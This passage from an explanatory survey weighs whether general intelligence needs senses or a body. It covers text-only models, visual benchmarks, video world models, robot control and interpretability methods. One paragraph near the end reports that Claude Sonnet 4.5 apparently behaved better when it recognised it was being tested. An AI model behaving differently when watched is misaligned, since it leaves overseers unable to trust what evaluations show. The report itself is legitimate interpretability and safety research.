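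Similar answers don't show that people and models reach them in the same way. Blind participants often explained their answers by what the maker wanted, for example that bright colours attract a child's attention. GPT-4 gave similar explanations, but it also justified its answer about instruction manuals with "Most I've seen", although it had never seen one. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether the model has anything like a person's causal understanding or relies on enormous amounts of text and memory.

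### Where text-only models differ from people

*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), by Qihui Xu and colleagues, covered 4,442 words and many kinds of experience besides colour. The final version appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. The researchers gave language models the same rating tasks that people had completed for two large collections, the Glasgow Norms and the Lancaster Norms. In the Glasgow Norms, an average of 33 people rated each word on nine scales, such as how pleasant or familiar it is. In the Lancaster Norms, people rated how strongly they experience a thing through each sense, and how much they use their hands, feet, mouth, head or torso when they deal with it.

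The models agreed with people most on qualities that have little to do with the senses, less on sensory qualities, and least on actions. For example, a model might match people closely on whether "flower" is a pleasant word, less closely on how much people experience flowers by smell, and least closely on how much they use their hands to interact with flowers.

This pattern fits the view that text carries less information about the body than about other subjects. It may partly reflect what people bother to write down. Novelists often describe pleasant and unpleasant events but rarely mention that someone used their torso to sit down. If so, the models lack information that text could in principle supply.

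A more recent result supports this reading. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes experiments in which models performed substantially better after some further training on people's sensory and motor ratings. *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) examines why this works. The ratings are just numbers, so the extra training gave the models no sensory input of their own. But the numbers came from people with bodies, so the models were learning indirectly from human senses.

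#### What adding images changed

Xu and colleagues also compared models trained only on text with models that had learned from images. The models with visual training were closer to people on the vision-related scales. In a commentary on the study, *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) say such comparisons can help separate what language contributes to a concept from what the senses contribute.

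The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of images, because commercial models also differ in size, training text and how developers refine them afterwards. A larger or better model might have improved without images. But a general improvement should have appeared on all the scales, and this one was greatest where images would be expected to help, so the images probably had some effect.

Trott describes a 2018 study with a similar result. Its model could use a large body of text and images from Google to predict how similar people would find two words. It did best on concrete words when it relied mostly on images, and on abstract words when it relied mostly on text. A picture helps little with a word like "chance", and abstract words are common. Trott cites an estimate that a five-word sentence has a 73 per cent chance of containing a word at least as abstract as "idea".

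These studies show that images can supply details about appearance that text leaves out. They don't show that images improve reasoning about other subjects, which would be needed to support the claim that thought depends on the senses. Neither study compared models that have the same information in different forms, which, as Chalmers pointed out, is the fair comparison.

### Whether language does more of the work than the senses

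Some researchers have turned the question round and asked whether human-like intelligence depends more on language than on the senses. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, argue that it may. Their article is an essay and reports no new experiment. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A vocabulary contains thousands of useful abstractions, such as exact numbers, that very few people could invent for themselves.
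2. Earlier generations discovered these abstractions, so anyone who learns the language gets them ready-made.
3. A system that has to predict text well must learn these abstractions and much of how the world that people write about works.
4. So language can give a powerful enough learner, whether a person or a machine, much of what makes human intelligence general.

The best evidence cited about people comes from those who never fully acquired language or later lost it. Deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language have trouble with some tasks about space and about what other people are thinking. Deaf adults without number words struggle to represent exact quantities, even when everyone around them counts. Some people who lose language after a stroke also do worse at reasoning tasks that involve no words.

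Evelina Fedorenko and other neuroscientists argue instead that language is for communication and thought is separate from it. They found that the brain areas that process sentences don't respond when people do arithmetic or work out what someone else believes. Lupyan and colleagues answer that language may be needed to develop an ability that later works without it. Adults who lose language can usually still understand other people's beliefs, which fits both views.

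For machines, the direct test would be to compare networks trained on language with equally capable networks trained on anything else. Lupyan and colleagues predict that networks without language would do well at what other animals do but struggle with analogies and with understanding other minds. Systems that learn from video or from their own actions could eventually test this. Networks can also learn from both language and images. Images can improve a language model's grasp of appearance, and the essay cites work in which adding language to the training of image networks made their internal representations much more like people's.

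#### Experience at second hand

Harnad objected that a model's words depend on the experience of the people who wrote its training text. That limits all of this evidence, and a better experiment of the same kind couldn't remove the limitation. Lupyan and colleagues accept his point, and describe what a model learns from text as "the world through human eyes". Blind people also learn about colour from people who can see.

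Someone could train a model only on text written by people born blind, but those writers learned from sighted people and have touched and heard things themselves. No text exists that was written by beings without senses, so these tests can't show whether intelligence could arise in a world where nothing had ever sensed anything.

Engineers who want to build general AI already have the text to train it on, so it makes no practical difference to them that the people who wrote it could see. The strong claim that text could never be enough is about the system's own senses, so its defenders can't dismiss a successful text-only model on the grounds that sighted people wrote its training text. No text-only model has settled the question so far. GPT-3 and the text-only GPT-4 fell well short of general intelligence, and today's leading models can process images, so their success in mathematics doesn't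 show what a model could achieve with text alone.

### When models can see but see badly

The leading models of late 2026 solve major mathematical problems but still make mistakes about simple pictures. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions were divided into 136 groups of four, with only small differences between the questions in each group. To count as reliable on a group, a model had to answer each of the four questions correctly four times.

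On a single try, the five best models got 96 to 98 per cent of the questions right. On the stricter measure, they averaged about 86 per cent, and the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4 per cent. Its single-try accuracy was 97.8 per cent, so it would have scored only about 70 per cent (0.978^16) on the stricter measure if its mistakes had been random. It scored higher because most of its mistakes were on a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time.

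Across all 18 models, 73 per cent of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31 per cent) and miscounting objects (23 per cent). The AI model Claude Fable 5.2 sorted the errors by cause, and a second model attributed almost the same share to visual perception. But 58 per cent of the questions included an image, so visual errors would have been common even if the models had failed every type of question equally often. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so 73 per cent is not an estimate of how often everyday mistakes involve vision.

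Even with those reservations, the models have a real weakness in vision. In a larger set of candidate questions, people did best on vision, with 84 per cent correct, and worst on mathematics and step-by-step procedures, with 76 per cent. On the final exam questions, the models averaged 98 per cent on mathematics and procedures and 83 per cent on vision. Reducing the reasoning effort of one model, Gemini 4 Carbon, lowered its reliability by 42 percentage points on mathematics and procedures but by only 3 on vision. If a model misses a detail when it first processes an image, thinking for longer may not recover it.

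Two other tests showed similar problems. *HumanSightBench* (2026) contains 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, and reports consistent weaknesses in the models tested. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) used tasks that require looking around an image repeatedly, such as counting separate regions. Three people averaged 96.1 per cent, while the best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of the 85 problems, or 10.6 per cent. Those models were older than the best ones in Kelly and colleagues' exam, so the gap may have narrowed. But its size gives some support to the embodied tradition's view that seeing is partly an activity, in which the observer chooses where to look next.

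#### A need for senses or a weak skill?

The models' weak vision may well be related to how much more they learn from text. A defender of the claim about senses might say that these errors show what happens when a mind develops from text instead of perception. But if good perception were necessary for good thinking, the models that saw worst should also have reasoned worst, and the exam provides some evidence on whether they did.

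Smaller models tended to be worse at both skills, but models were often much better at one than the other. Gemini 4 Argon tied for first place on reasoning and language, where it was reliable on 89 per cent of the groups, but scored only 67 per cent on vision. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 82 per cent on reasoning and language and 31 per cent on vision. There were only 18 groups of reasoning and language questions, so these scores are rough, but gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

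The weakness is also shrinking. GPT-6 Astra was reliable on 74 per cent of the vision groups, and the later GPT-6.2 Astra on 90 per cent. The weakness therefore looks more like a gap in skill that developers are closing than a basic barrier.

Poor vision still matters to whether a system counts as general AI, because much intellectual work involves reading charts, diagrams and photographs, and a model that misreads them can't fully replace a sighted analyst. But people born blind can't see a printed chart either, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence.

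## What systems with senses and bodies have shown

If general intelligence depends on senses or a body, systems that learn by sensing and acting should gain general abilities that other systems lack. Yann LeCun, who built some of the first convolutional networks, expects something like this. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist and raised a reported 1 billion dollars for AMI, a company whose systems learn largely from video. He thinks language models are useful but will never reach real intelligence, because text leaves out most of how the physical world works. As evidence, he points out that there are no household robots and that no machine can do what a house cat can.

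LeCun's claim is more about senses than bodies, since he expects AI to learn mostly by watching. Fellous and colleagues hypothesise that general intelligence requires a body, partly because the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have one. But those agents also share other traits, such as needing food, that nobody concludes general AI must have.

### How much data a child sees

LeCun's best-known argument compares amounts of data. He says that all the text on the internet comes to roughly 10^14 bytes, and that a four-year-old has taken in about the same amount through vision alone. The child's side of the sum goes like this:

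1. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds.
2. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres between them.
3. If each fibre carries one byte per second, the eyes send the brain 2 million bytes per second.
4. Over 57.6 million seconds, that makes about 1.15 × 10^14 bytes.

LeCun's figure for the text is 30 trillion words, according to gentic.news' *The Intelligence Gap*. At about six bytes per word, including the space, that is 1.8 × 10^14 bytes, so the two totals are similar.

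The result depends heavily on the assumed rate per fibre. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) records an earlier version in which LeCun assumed ten bytes per second and a smaller collection of text, and calculated that the child had seen 50 times more data than the largest language models. The child's lead has since disappeared because those assumptions changed.

A bigger problem is that bytes measure how much a channel carries, not how much a learner can use. By this method, a child who stares at a blank wall for an hour receives as much data as one who watches somebody cook. LeCun accepts that video is repetitive, but says a system that learns by prediction needs repetition. He has a point, because the static on an untuned television hardly repeats and a learner can get nothing from it. But the same example shows that the number of bytes is a poor guide to how much there is to learn.

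LeCun's own account of learning also counts against the comparison. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says an intelligent system should discard the details it cannot predict, which would include much of what reaches a child's eyes. He also mentions that the planets' movements became far easier to predict once people realised the Earth orbits the Sun. People had watched the sky for thousands of years before they worked that out, but a child can learn it from one sentence.

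Measured in words instead of bytes, as in Patel's comparison, language models take in far more data than people do. Scientific American describes a simple model that learned the narrow skill of matching words to images from only 61 hours of a child's sights and sounds, about 0.4 per cent of a four-year-old's waking life. Patel also points out that blind people are no less intelligent for missing the 10^14 bytes of visual data that LeCun cites.

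### World models

A world model predicts what will happen next, given the current situation and a possible action. LeCun prefers a kind called a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts a summary of the next scene instead of every pixel. Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll left or right. A network that predicts pixels can minimise its average squared error by showing a faint ball on both sides, even though the real ball only ever rolls to one. A summary can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as where each droplet lands when a bottle spills.

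In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained such a system at Meta on more than a million hours of video. They hid parts of each clip. One network, the encoder, turned the visible parts into vectors, and another predicted the vectors for the hidden parts. This task would be trivial if the encoder gave every clip the same vector. To prevent that, the researchers took the target vectors from a second copy of the encoder, whose weights slowly followed those of the first.

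They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with data on how its gripper moved. The predictor learned how each movement changes the scene. The robot uses it to plan:

1. A person supplies a photograph of the desired result, and the encoder turns it into vectors.
2. The planner tries 800 random movements in the model and compares each predicted result with the goal.
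3. It keeps the best movements, tries new ones similar to them, and repeats this for ten rounds.
4. The robot makes the chosen movement, takes a new picture and plans again.

The researchers tested the system in two laboratories that were not in its training data. Each movement took 16 seconds to plan. The system always moved the arm to the right place, but it grasped a cup in only 65 per cent of trials and a box in 25 per cent. When given extra photographs of the intermediate steps, it picked up a cup and put it somewhere else in 80 per cent of trials, and did the same with a box in 65 per cent. Each success rate is rough because it comes from about 20 trials.

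A million hours is more than 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. The comparison is inexact because the model's video was low-resolution and the model was much smaller than a brain. Still, a model with far more hours of viewing than any child remained much clumsier, which suggests that something matters more than the amount of visual data.

In October 2026, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues reported a much larger successor in *RoboJEPA*. They used a newer version of the encoder and trained predictors with up to 8 billion weights on data from 12 kinds of robot, including 6,692 hours of recorded actions. Given only a photograph of the intended result, the largest model grasped an object in 67 per cent of trials, lifted one in 50 per cent, and picked one up and placed it elsewhere in 27 per cent. Larger models generally did better. In simulated kitchens, the models learned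 first to move the arm, then to move it while holding something, then to avoid obstacles, and finally to push objects. Learning to push objects took about 100 times as much computing power as learning to move the arm.

This is good evidence that physical skills improve with more training, but it doesn't show that these skills lead to other abilities. RoboJEPA doesn't use text, so nobody can ask it a question. Assran and colleagues got V-JEPA 2 to answer questions about videos, but only after connecting it to a language model.

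### Language models that control robots

A vision-language-action model starts as a network trained on text and images. Its developers then train it on recordings of robots at work, many of them controlled remotely by people. The model takes a camera image and an instruction such as "put the cup on the plate" and produces movements. One common design divides each direction of movement into small steps and gives each step its own token, so the model can predict a movement much as it predicts a word.

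These models can show whether knowledge from text carries over to action. In 2023, Google DeepMind found some evidence that it does, using its RT-2 model. When asked what could serve as a hammer, RT-2 chose a rock. It succeeded at 62 per cent of tasks in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32 per cent for its predecessor, RT-1, which had not learned from as much web data. But RT-2 was also much larger, which may explain part of the improvement.

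Later results show how limited this transfer can be. Zholus and colleagues also tested π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence. It succeeded in 53 per cent of pick-and-place trials but only 5 per cent of grasping trials, and it never lifted an object as instructed. They warn against comparing these figures directly with RoboJEPA's, because π0.5 received written instructions instead of photographs and was trained differently. They suspect that π0.5 failed at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in its robot data. If so, learning the word from text was not enough to connect it to the right movement.

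*RoboAlign* (2026) tests more directly whether better reasoning improves action. The researchers built robot controllers from language models that had extra training in reasoning about physical tasks. These controllers did not do significantly better than one built from the original model, and they often did worse. The researchers attribute this to the gap between language and detailed movements, and propose rewarding a model's reasoning according to the accuracy of the resulting movements.

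Watching people can help more directly. The model in *VLA-JEPA* (2026) learned partly from videos of people, who often try again when they fail to pick something up. It learned to reopen its gripper after a failed grasp, while the models it was compared with did not. But every model failed to place an object on the top level of a shelf, because the training data contained no shelves.

Transfer from action to reasoning matters more than the reverse for the claim that general intelligence needs a body. If acting in the world is the basis of thought, robot training should improve a model's general reasoning. *Unified Embodied VLM Reasoning with Robotic Action via Autoregressive Discretized Pre-training* (2025) gives some reason to doubt this. The model's training data included questions and answers to keep it from losing its ability to reason as it learned to control a robot. This suggests that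 learning to act doesn't automatically improve reasoning, though it may still be able to.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are embodied, and they have had far more practice in the real world than most robots. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports the company's own figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo's cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95 per cent fewer that caused serious injuries or deaths.

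On 11 November 2026, however, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Three had entered a section of freeway closed for construction, and another had tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Aguilar Prieto (2026) notes in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company had offered freeway driving in five of its 13 areas. The cars continued to drive on city streets.

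The safety record and the suspension are compatible. Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California only in November 2025, so most of the 270 million miles were probably on other roads. A car that is very good at avoiding crashes can still misjudge an unusual situation. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so older miles may be weak evidence about its current cars. He also points out that remote staff can help when a car has trouble.

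Waymo's cars have driven 270 million miles, which would take an average American driver about 20,000 years. This experience has made them good at driving, but there is no sign that it has given them general intelligence. That is evidence that a body and a lot of experience are not enough to produce it. The evidence doesn't show whether they are necessary, because Waymo designed its cars only to drive.

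### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make computers match adults at draughts or intelligence tests than to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Like Brooks, he explained it by evolution, which has worked on seeing and moving for so long that people do both without noticing how much work their brains are doing. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, and people are not very good at it. LeCun gives the example of integrals, which science-fiction writers once used to test a robot's intelligence. They are hard for people but fairly easy for computers.

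The paradox shows that what people find difficult is a poor guide to what will be difficult for machines, but not that machines need physical skill to reason.

One explanation is that physical skill is a separate ability that has fallen behind for practical reasons. Robot data are scarce. All the recorded actions used to train RoboJEPA come to less than half of a four-year-old's waking hours, and they are spread across 12 kinds of robot. Practice is also slow. A computer can check many proofs in the time a robot takes to make one failed attempt at holding a cup. In a statement published by Fellous and colleagues, the neuroscience student Matthew Jacobsen argues that robots also lack good sensors, such as skin with a fine sense of touch. Thick gloves would likewise make a person clumsy without making them less intelligent.

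The other interpretation is that physical skill is the missing basis of general intelligence, and systems without it will eventually stop improving. AI's recent results in mathematics count against this, as they do against Brooks's view. LeCun could answer that mathematics consists of symbols, which he agrees language models handle well. But if mathematics doesn't need a physical basis, it is harder to argue that intelligence in general does.

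Part of this disagreement is about definitions. LeCun rejects the term "general intelligence" because he thinks human intelligence is specialised, and he wants machines that understand the physical world and can plan in it. Clumsiness is a serious failing by that standard, but for general AI it matters only when intellectual work depends on physical understanding. For example, an engineer may have to judge whether a mechanic's hand will fit behind an engine.

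The evidence so far favours the view that physical skill is a separate ability, but two problems weaken it. Most robot models start from language models, so when they reason well, that ability may come from their text training. They also get so little robot training that it might not improve their reasoning even if much more would.

For a fair test, researchers would take two identical language models, train one on a very large amount of robot experience and the other on an equal amount of ordinary video, and compare them on problems unrelated to robots. If the first model did better, that would be real evidence that acting in the world improves thought. The data for such a test may soon exist. Zholus and colleagues mention that the company Dyna Robotics has already trained a model on a million hours of video of people and robots.

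## Experiments that look inside trained networks

A neuroscientist can record only a small fraction of the cells in a living human brain, and can never return the brain to exactly the same state for a second try. Someone who studies a trained network can read every weight, record the activity of every unit, and run the same input again with the same result. They can also change any number to see what happens, then change it back. Interpretability research, which tries to find out what computations a trained model carries out, has explained some of them, but it has also shown that trained networks are not easy to explain even with this access. This suggests that a lack of data is not the only thing that stops people from understanding brains.

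### Small systems with known wiring

The crustacean nerve cells that Byrnes mentioned form the stomatogastric ganglion, which drives the muscles of a crab's or lobster's stomach in two rhythms. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Eve Marder, May/June 2020* (2020), neuroscientists had a wiring diagram for one of these rhythms by 1980, along with a fairly good idea of how it worked. But they could not yet explain how the cells keep their places in the cycle when the channels that carry their electrical signals all react at different speeds, or why the circuit needs thirty chemicals to adjust its behaviour rather than three.

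Even the wiring was hard to establish. *Understanding Brains* (Marder, 2015) reports that nine different circuits fit the recordings Marder and Judith Eisen had made from three types of cell. They identified the real circuit by disabling individual cells with light. A later computer model of just five cells showed that three entirely different mechanisms could change the rhythm in almost the same way, so a complete wiring diagram may not show which mechanism is operating.

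*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) describes the test of neuroscience's methods that Gershman cites. The test used a chip from early home computers and games consoles, which has 3,510 transistors and which engineers understand at every level. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip starting up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, then removed transistors one at a time. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. A few hundred others mattered to only one or two games.

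Each transistor does a small part of a general job, such as adding two binary digits, though a careless researcher might conclude that the chip contains transistors specific to Donkey Kong. The activity of some transistors also closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. Another analysis correctly identified the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory, but did not come close to explaining how the chip computes.

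The task was part of the problem, because starting a game uses many parts of the chip at once. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would have taught them more if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. People who study networks can choose inputs just as freely. The other problem was studying individual transistors, since engineers explain the chip in terms of modules such as adders and registers, each made of many transistors. A network's individual units may also be the wrong parts to study.

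### Why one unit has several meanings

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept across many units.

Two units are enough to represent three concepts. Suppose the units take these values when a text is about one of them:

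| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1 | 0 |
| Taxes | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Violins | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Unit 1 is hard to interpret on its own because it rises for dogs and falls for both taxes and violins. But the two units together can distinguish all three concepts. The test for a concept multiplies each unit's activity by the concept's number for that unit in the table, then adds the results. When the text is about taxes, the test for taxes gives 1 and the other two give −0.5, so ignoring negative results leaves the right answer.

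If the text is about both dogs and taxes, the activities add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and the tests for dogs and taxes each give 0.5. The signal is weaker, but this matters little if the concepts rarely occur together. Most concepts are absent from most sentences, so a language model can represent many concepts with the same units. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic showed that small networks learn such arrangements when the concepts are rare enough.

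### How a sparse autoencoder separates the meanings

A researcher who has only the activities, and not the table, has to work out which combinations of units stand for concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that searches for them automatically:

1. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activity in one layer.
2. They train the autoencoder to convert each recording into a longer list of numbers, called features, and then rebuild the original recording from those features.
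3. They penalise the autoencoder both for errors in the rebuilt recording and for using many features at once.
4. They read the texts that activate each feature most strongly and give the feature a label.
5. They change the feature's activity in the language model to see whether the output changes as the label suggests.

The penalty can be written as:

penalty = squared error + *λ* × total feature activity

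The number *λ* sets how much weight the researchers give to using few features. In the example, an autoencoder could use features that each track one unit. A text about taxes would then activate two features, with a total activity of 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37. A single feature for taxes could represent the same text with an activity of 1, so the penalty is lower when features match concepts.

The penalty can also make the results misleading. A text about dogs and taxes requires a total activity of 2 if each topic has its own feature, but only 1 if a single feature represents the combination. If people often wrote about dog licences, an autoencoder with spare capacity might learn that combined feature. Larger autoencoders tend to split topics more finely, so the features they find are not a definitive list of the model's concepts.

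The method still finds a lot. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had identified how one of its commercial models, Claude Sonnet, represented millions of concepts. Gyges's *Do we understand how neural networks work?* describes one feature that was active when the model discussed the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers fixed that feature at a high value, the model brought up the bridge whether or not it made sense. This is much better evidence than the correlation between transistors and pixels, because the researchers changed the feature and got the effect they expected.

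### Tracing the capital of Texas

Knowing which concepts are active doesn't explain how a model gets from one to another. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out that a sparse autoencoder's features usually combine very many units, each with its own non-linear step, so tracing causes through them produces circuits too large to be useful. They explored transcoders, which imitate what part of a layer does instead of only describing its activity. Each transcoder is trained to produce the same output as that part from the same input, using only a few active features.

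Ameisen and colleagues built on this idea to follow a model's computation on a single prompt:

1. They train transcoder features to imitate the small network that processes each token's vector in each layer.
2. They run the prompt and record the active features. Wherever the imitation differs from the original, they add a correction, which has no explanation of its own.
3. They copy the original model's attention shares and hold them fixed. Each feature's direct effect on a later one is then its activity times the strength of the connection. An activity of 4 and a strength of 0.5, for example, would contribute 2.
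4. They remove features and connections that have little influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and other parts, and reduces the behaviour explained by 20 per cent.
5. They group similar features by hand and draw the main steps as a diagram.
6. They test the diagram by changing those features in the original model.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. They gave it the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly continued with "Austin". The model could have done this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised a similar sentence.

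The diagram contained both routes from Dallas to Austin. In the indirect route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The word "capital" activated features that favour naming a capital city, and these combined with the Texas features to favour "Austin". The other route ran more directly from Dallas to Austin.

To check that the two-step route mattered, the researchers suppressed groups of features in the original model. Without the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker and the model named other state capitals. Without the features that favour naming a capital, it gave answers that weren't capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found by asking the same question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised sentence about Dallas could not explain that answer, because Sacramento is the capital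 of California, which the prompt never mentioned.

The method can also show that researchers' expectations were wrong. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a line of verse ending in "grab it" and expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the next line. Instead, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began that line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". They found such planning features in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the method missed them.

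### A small network explained almost completely

The best explanations so far are of much smaller networks. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer that had learned modular addition, the addition people do on a clock, where five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Their "clock" had 113 numbers instead of 12. They trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It memorised those first and started to get the others right only much later in training.

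Nobody had told the network how to add. By studying its weights and activity, Nanda and colleagues found that it placed the numbers around circles and combined their angles. On an ordinary clock, the method would work like this:

1. Turn 9 into an angle of 270 degrees and 5 into an angle of 150 degrees.
2. Combine them to get 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees.
3. Score every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and 60 degrees. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbour 3 scores 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.
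4. Choose the answer with the highest score.

With 113 numbers, neighbours are only about 3 degrees apart, so a wrong answer could score 0.998. The network avoided this problem by using five circles, each with the numbers in a different order. If a second clock hand moved 150 degrees an hour instead of 30, the right answer, 2, would still score 1 on that hand's circle, but 3 would score −0.87. Adding the scores from both circles would give the right answer a total of 2 and its neighbour 0.

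The network stored the cosine and sine of each angle and combined them using a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

This account explained about 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores. When the researchers removed activity that the account did not need, the network did as well as before or better. But nobody had explained exactly how the units in the middle of the network did the multiplication. In 2024 Chun Hei Yip and colleagues showed that together the units approximate an integral, a sum over infinitely many small steps.

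So people can recover a short, exact algorithm from more than 200,000 weights learned in training, which shows that training does not always produce something inexplicable. But Nanda and colleagues knew exactly what their system was supposed to do, an advantage that Marder says researchers lack for most of the brain. There is no comparable mathematical description of answering a question well.

### How much of a large model researchers can explain

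Results for language models are far less complete. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published were successes, and even in those the method captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Another measure is how well a model still works when an interpretable imitation replaces part of it. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on a small research model with 18 layers, without the corrections they use to trace a single prompt. With their best imitation in place, the model chose the same next token as the original in about 50 per cent of cases. They left out tokens very easy to predict, so the figure would be higher for ordinary text. At 50 per cent, though, the model would match the original for ten tokens in a row only about once in 1,000 tries.

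Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI got a similar result in 2024 with a sparse autoencoder that found 16 million features in GPT-4. When they replaced the activity in one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

Circuit tracing is particularly weak at explaining attention. It holds the attention shares fixed, so it shows what information moved from one word to another but not why it moved. For some prompts, that is the most important step. Anthropic's researchers have since extended the method to explain attention.

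An imitation can also reach the right answer by different steps from the original model. Because a transcoder is penalized for using many features, it might skip a middle step and connect Dallas directly to Austin, even if the original model goes through Texas. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat their diagrams as hypotheses and rely most on how the original model's output changes when they intervene on it.

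The work is also slow. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that people need a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of tens of words. At three hours per 50 words, a 5,000-word chain of reasoning would take 300 hours, even if the method worked every time. The leading models of 2026 are far more capable than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and nobody has published a similarly detailed account of how one of them found a major mathematical proof.

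### Simpler networks and more modest goals

One response is to train networks that are easier to read from the start. In November 2025 Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described small transformers trained with nearly all their weights forced to zero, so each unit had only a few connections. They then found compact circuits for simple tasks in Python code. For example, a piece of quoted text in a program has to end with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In one network, one unit detected quotation marks and another distinguished single marks from double ones. Attention then copied the type of mark to the place where the text ended. The circuit still worked when the researchers disabled the rest of the network, and the network failed at the task without the circuit.

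Gao and colleagues estimated that these networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones with the same ability. No company is likely to build its best model this way unless that requirement falls a lot. But the work shows that some of the difficulty of understanding networks comes from how people train them rather than from the tasks.

Researchers also use AI to write the explanations. *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) describes a demonstration by the research lab Transluce, which had trained one model to summarise what activates the units of another, Llama 3.1 8B. Asked whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger, Llama chose 9.11. The summaries linked some of its most active units to dates, the 9/11 attacks and Bible verses. As a date or a verse number, 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the units for dates and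 Bible verses, Llama answered correctly.

In December 2025, Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained language models to take another model's internal activity as input and answer questions about it in ordinary English. Such models could examine far more activity than people can, but they are also opaque and may give plausible but false answers. Researchers can still test an explanation without understanding how the model produced it, by checking whether the explanation predicts what a unit will do on new text or what will happen when they suppress that unit.

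Other researchers have lowered their aims. In March 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders were worse than linear probes at detecting whether a user meant harm. A linear probe is a much simpler method that learns a single weighted sum of the model's activity from labelled examples. The team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders. That December it argued for judging methods by whether they help with specific safety problems, an approach it called pragmatic interpretability, and it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer whole models.

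Partial knowledge of a model can be useful even when the rest of it is not understood. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic found internal representations that were active when the model was apparently being tested. Suppressing some of them made the model misbehave more often in tests, so part of its good behaviour may have depended on recognising a test.

Gao argued instead for continuing to seek full explanations. The choice depends partly on what people want to find out. A probe can detect a problem that researchers already have examples of, but they would need an account with no important gaps to rule out problems nobody has thought of. Even an account that covers 95 per cent of a model's behaviour could miss a rare but dangerous fault. The pragmatic researchers' best reply is that nobody may finish a complete account in time for it to help.

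Few researchers work towards either aim. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that in early 2025 about 0.1 per cent as many people worked on interpretability as on making AI more capable, with 0.01 per cent as much funding.

### Whether the builders already understand their networks

Leaders of AI companies have said that they don't understand their own models well. At a conference in Geneva in May 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company "certainly" had not solved interpretability. On 27 March 2025 Anthropic wrote that "we don’t understand how models do most of the things they do". The following month its chief executive, Amodei, called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Yudkowsky and Soares report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also acknowledged the problem in 2025.

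In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told US and UK authorities that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Nanda replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known this was false, and one of the firm's partners later conceded that the claim was false.

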